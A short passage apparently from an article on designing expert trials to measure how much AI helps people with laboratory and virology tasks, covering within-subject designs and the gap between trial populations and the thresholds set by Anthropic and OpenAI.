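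One proposed solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Comparing each expert with themselves removes much of the variation between people, so a trial needs fewer experts. But the two tasks must be equally hard, and what an expert learns from AI on the first could help them on the second. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now so they have time to work out such problems.

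Many of the people who matter for policy fall between the two groups. Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's "High" threshold both concern people with a basic technical background. Someone with a science degree, a year in a laboratory and a lot of practice using AI would have been too experienced for the eight-week laboratory trial and not experienced enough for Anthropic's virology trial.
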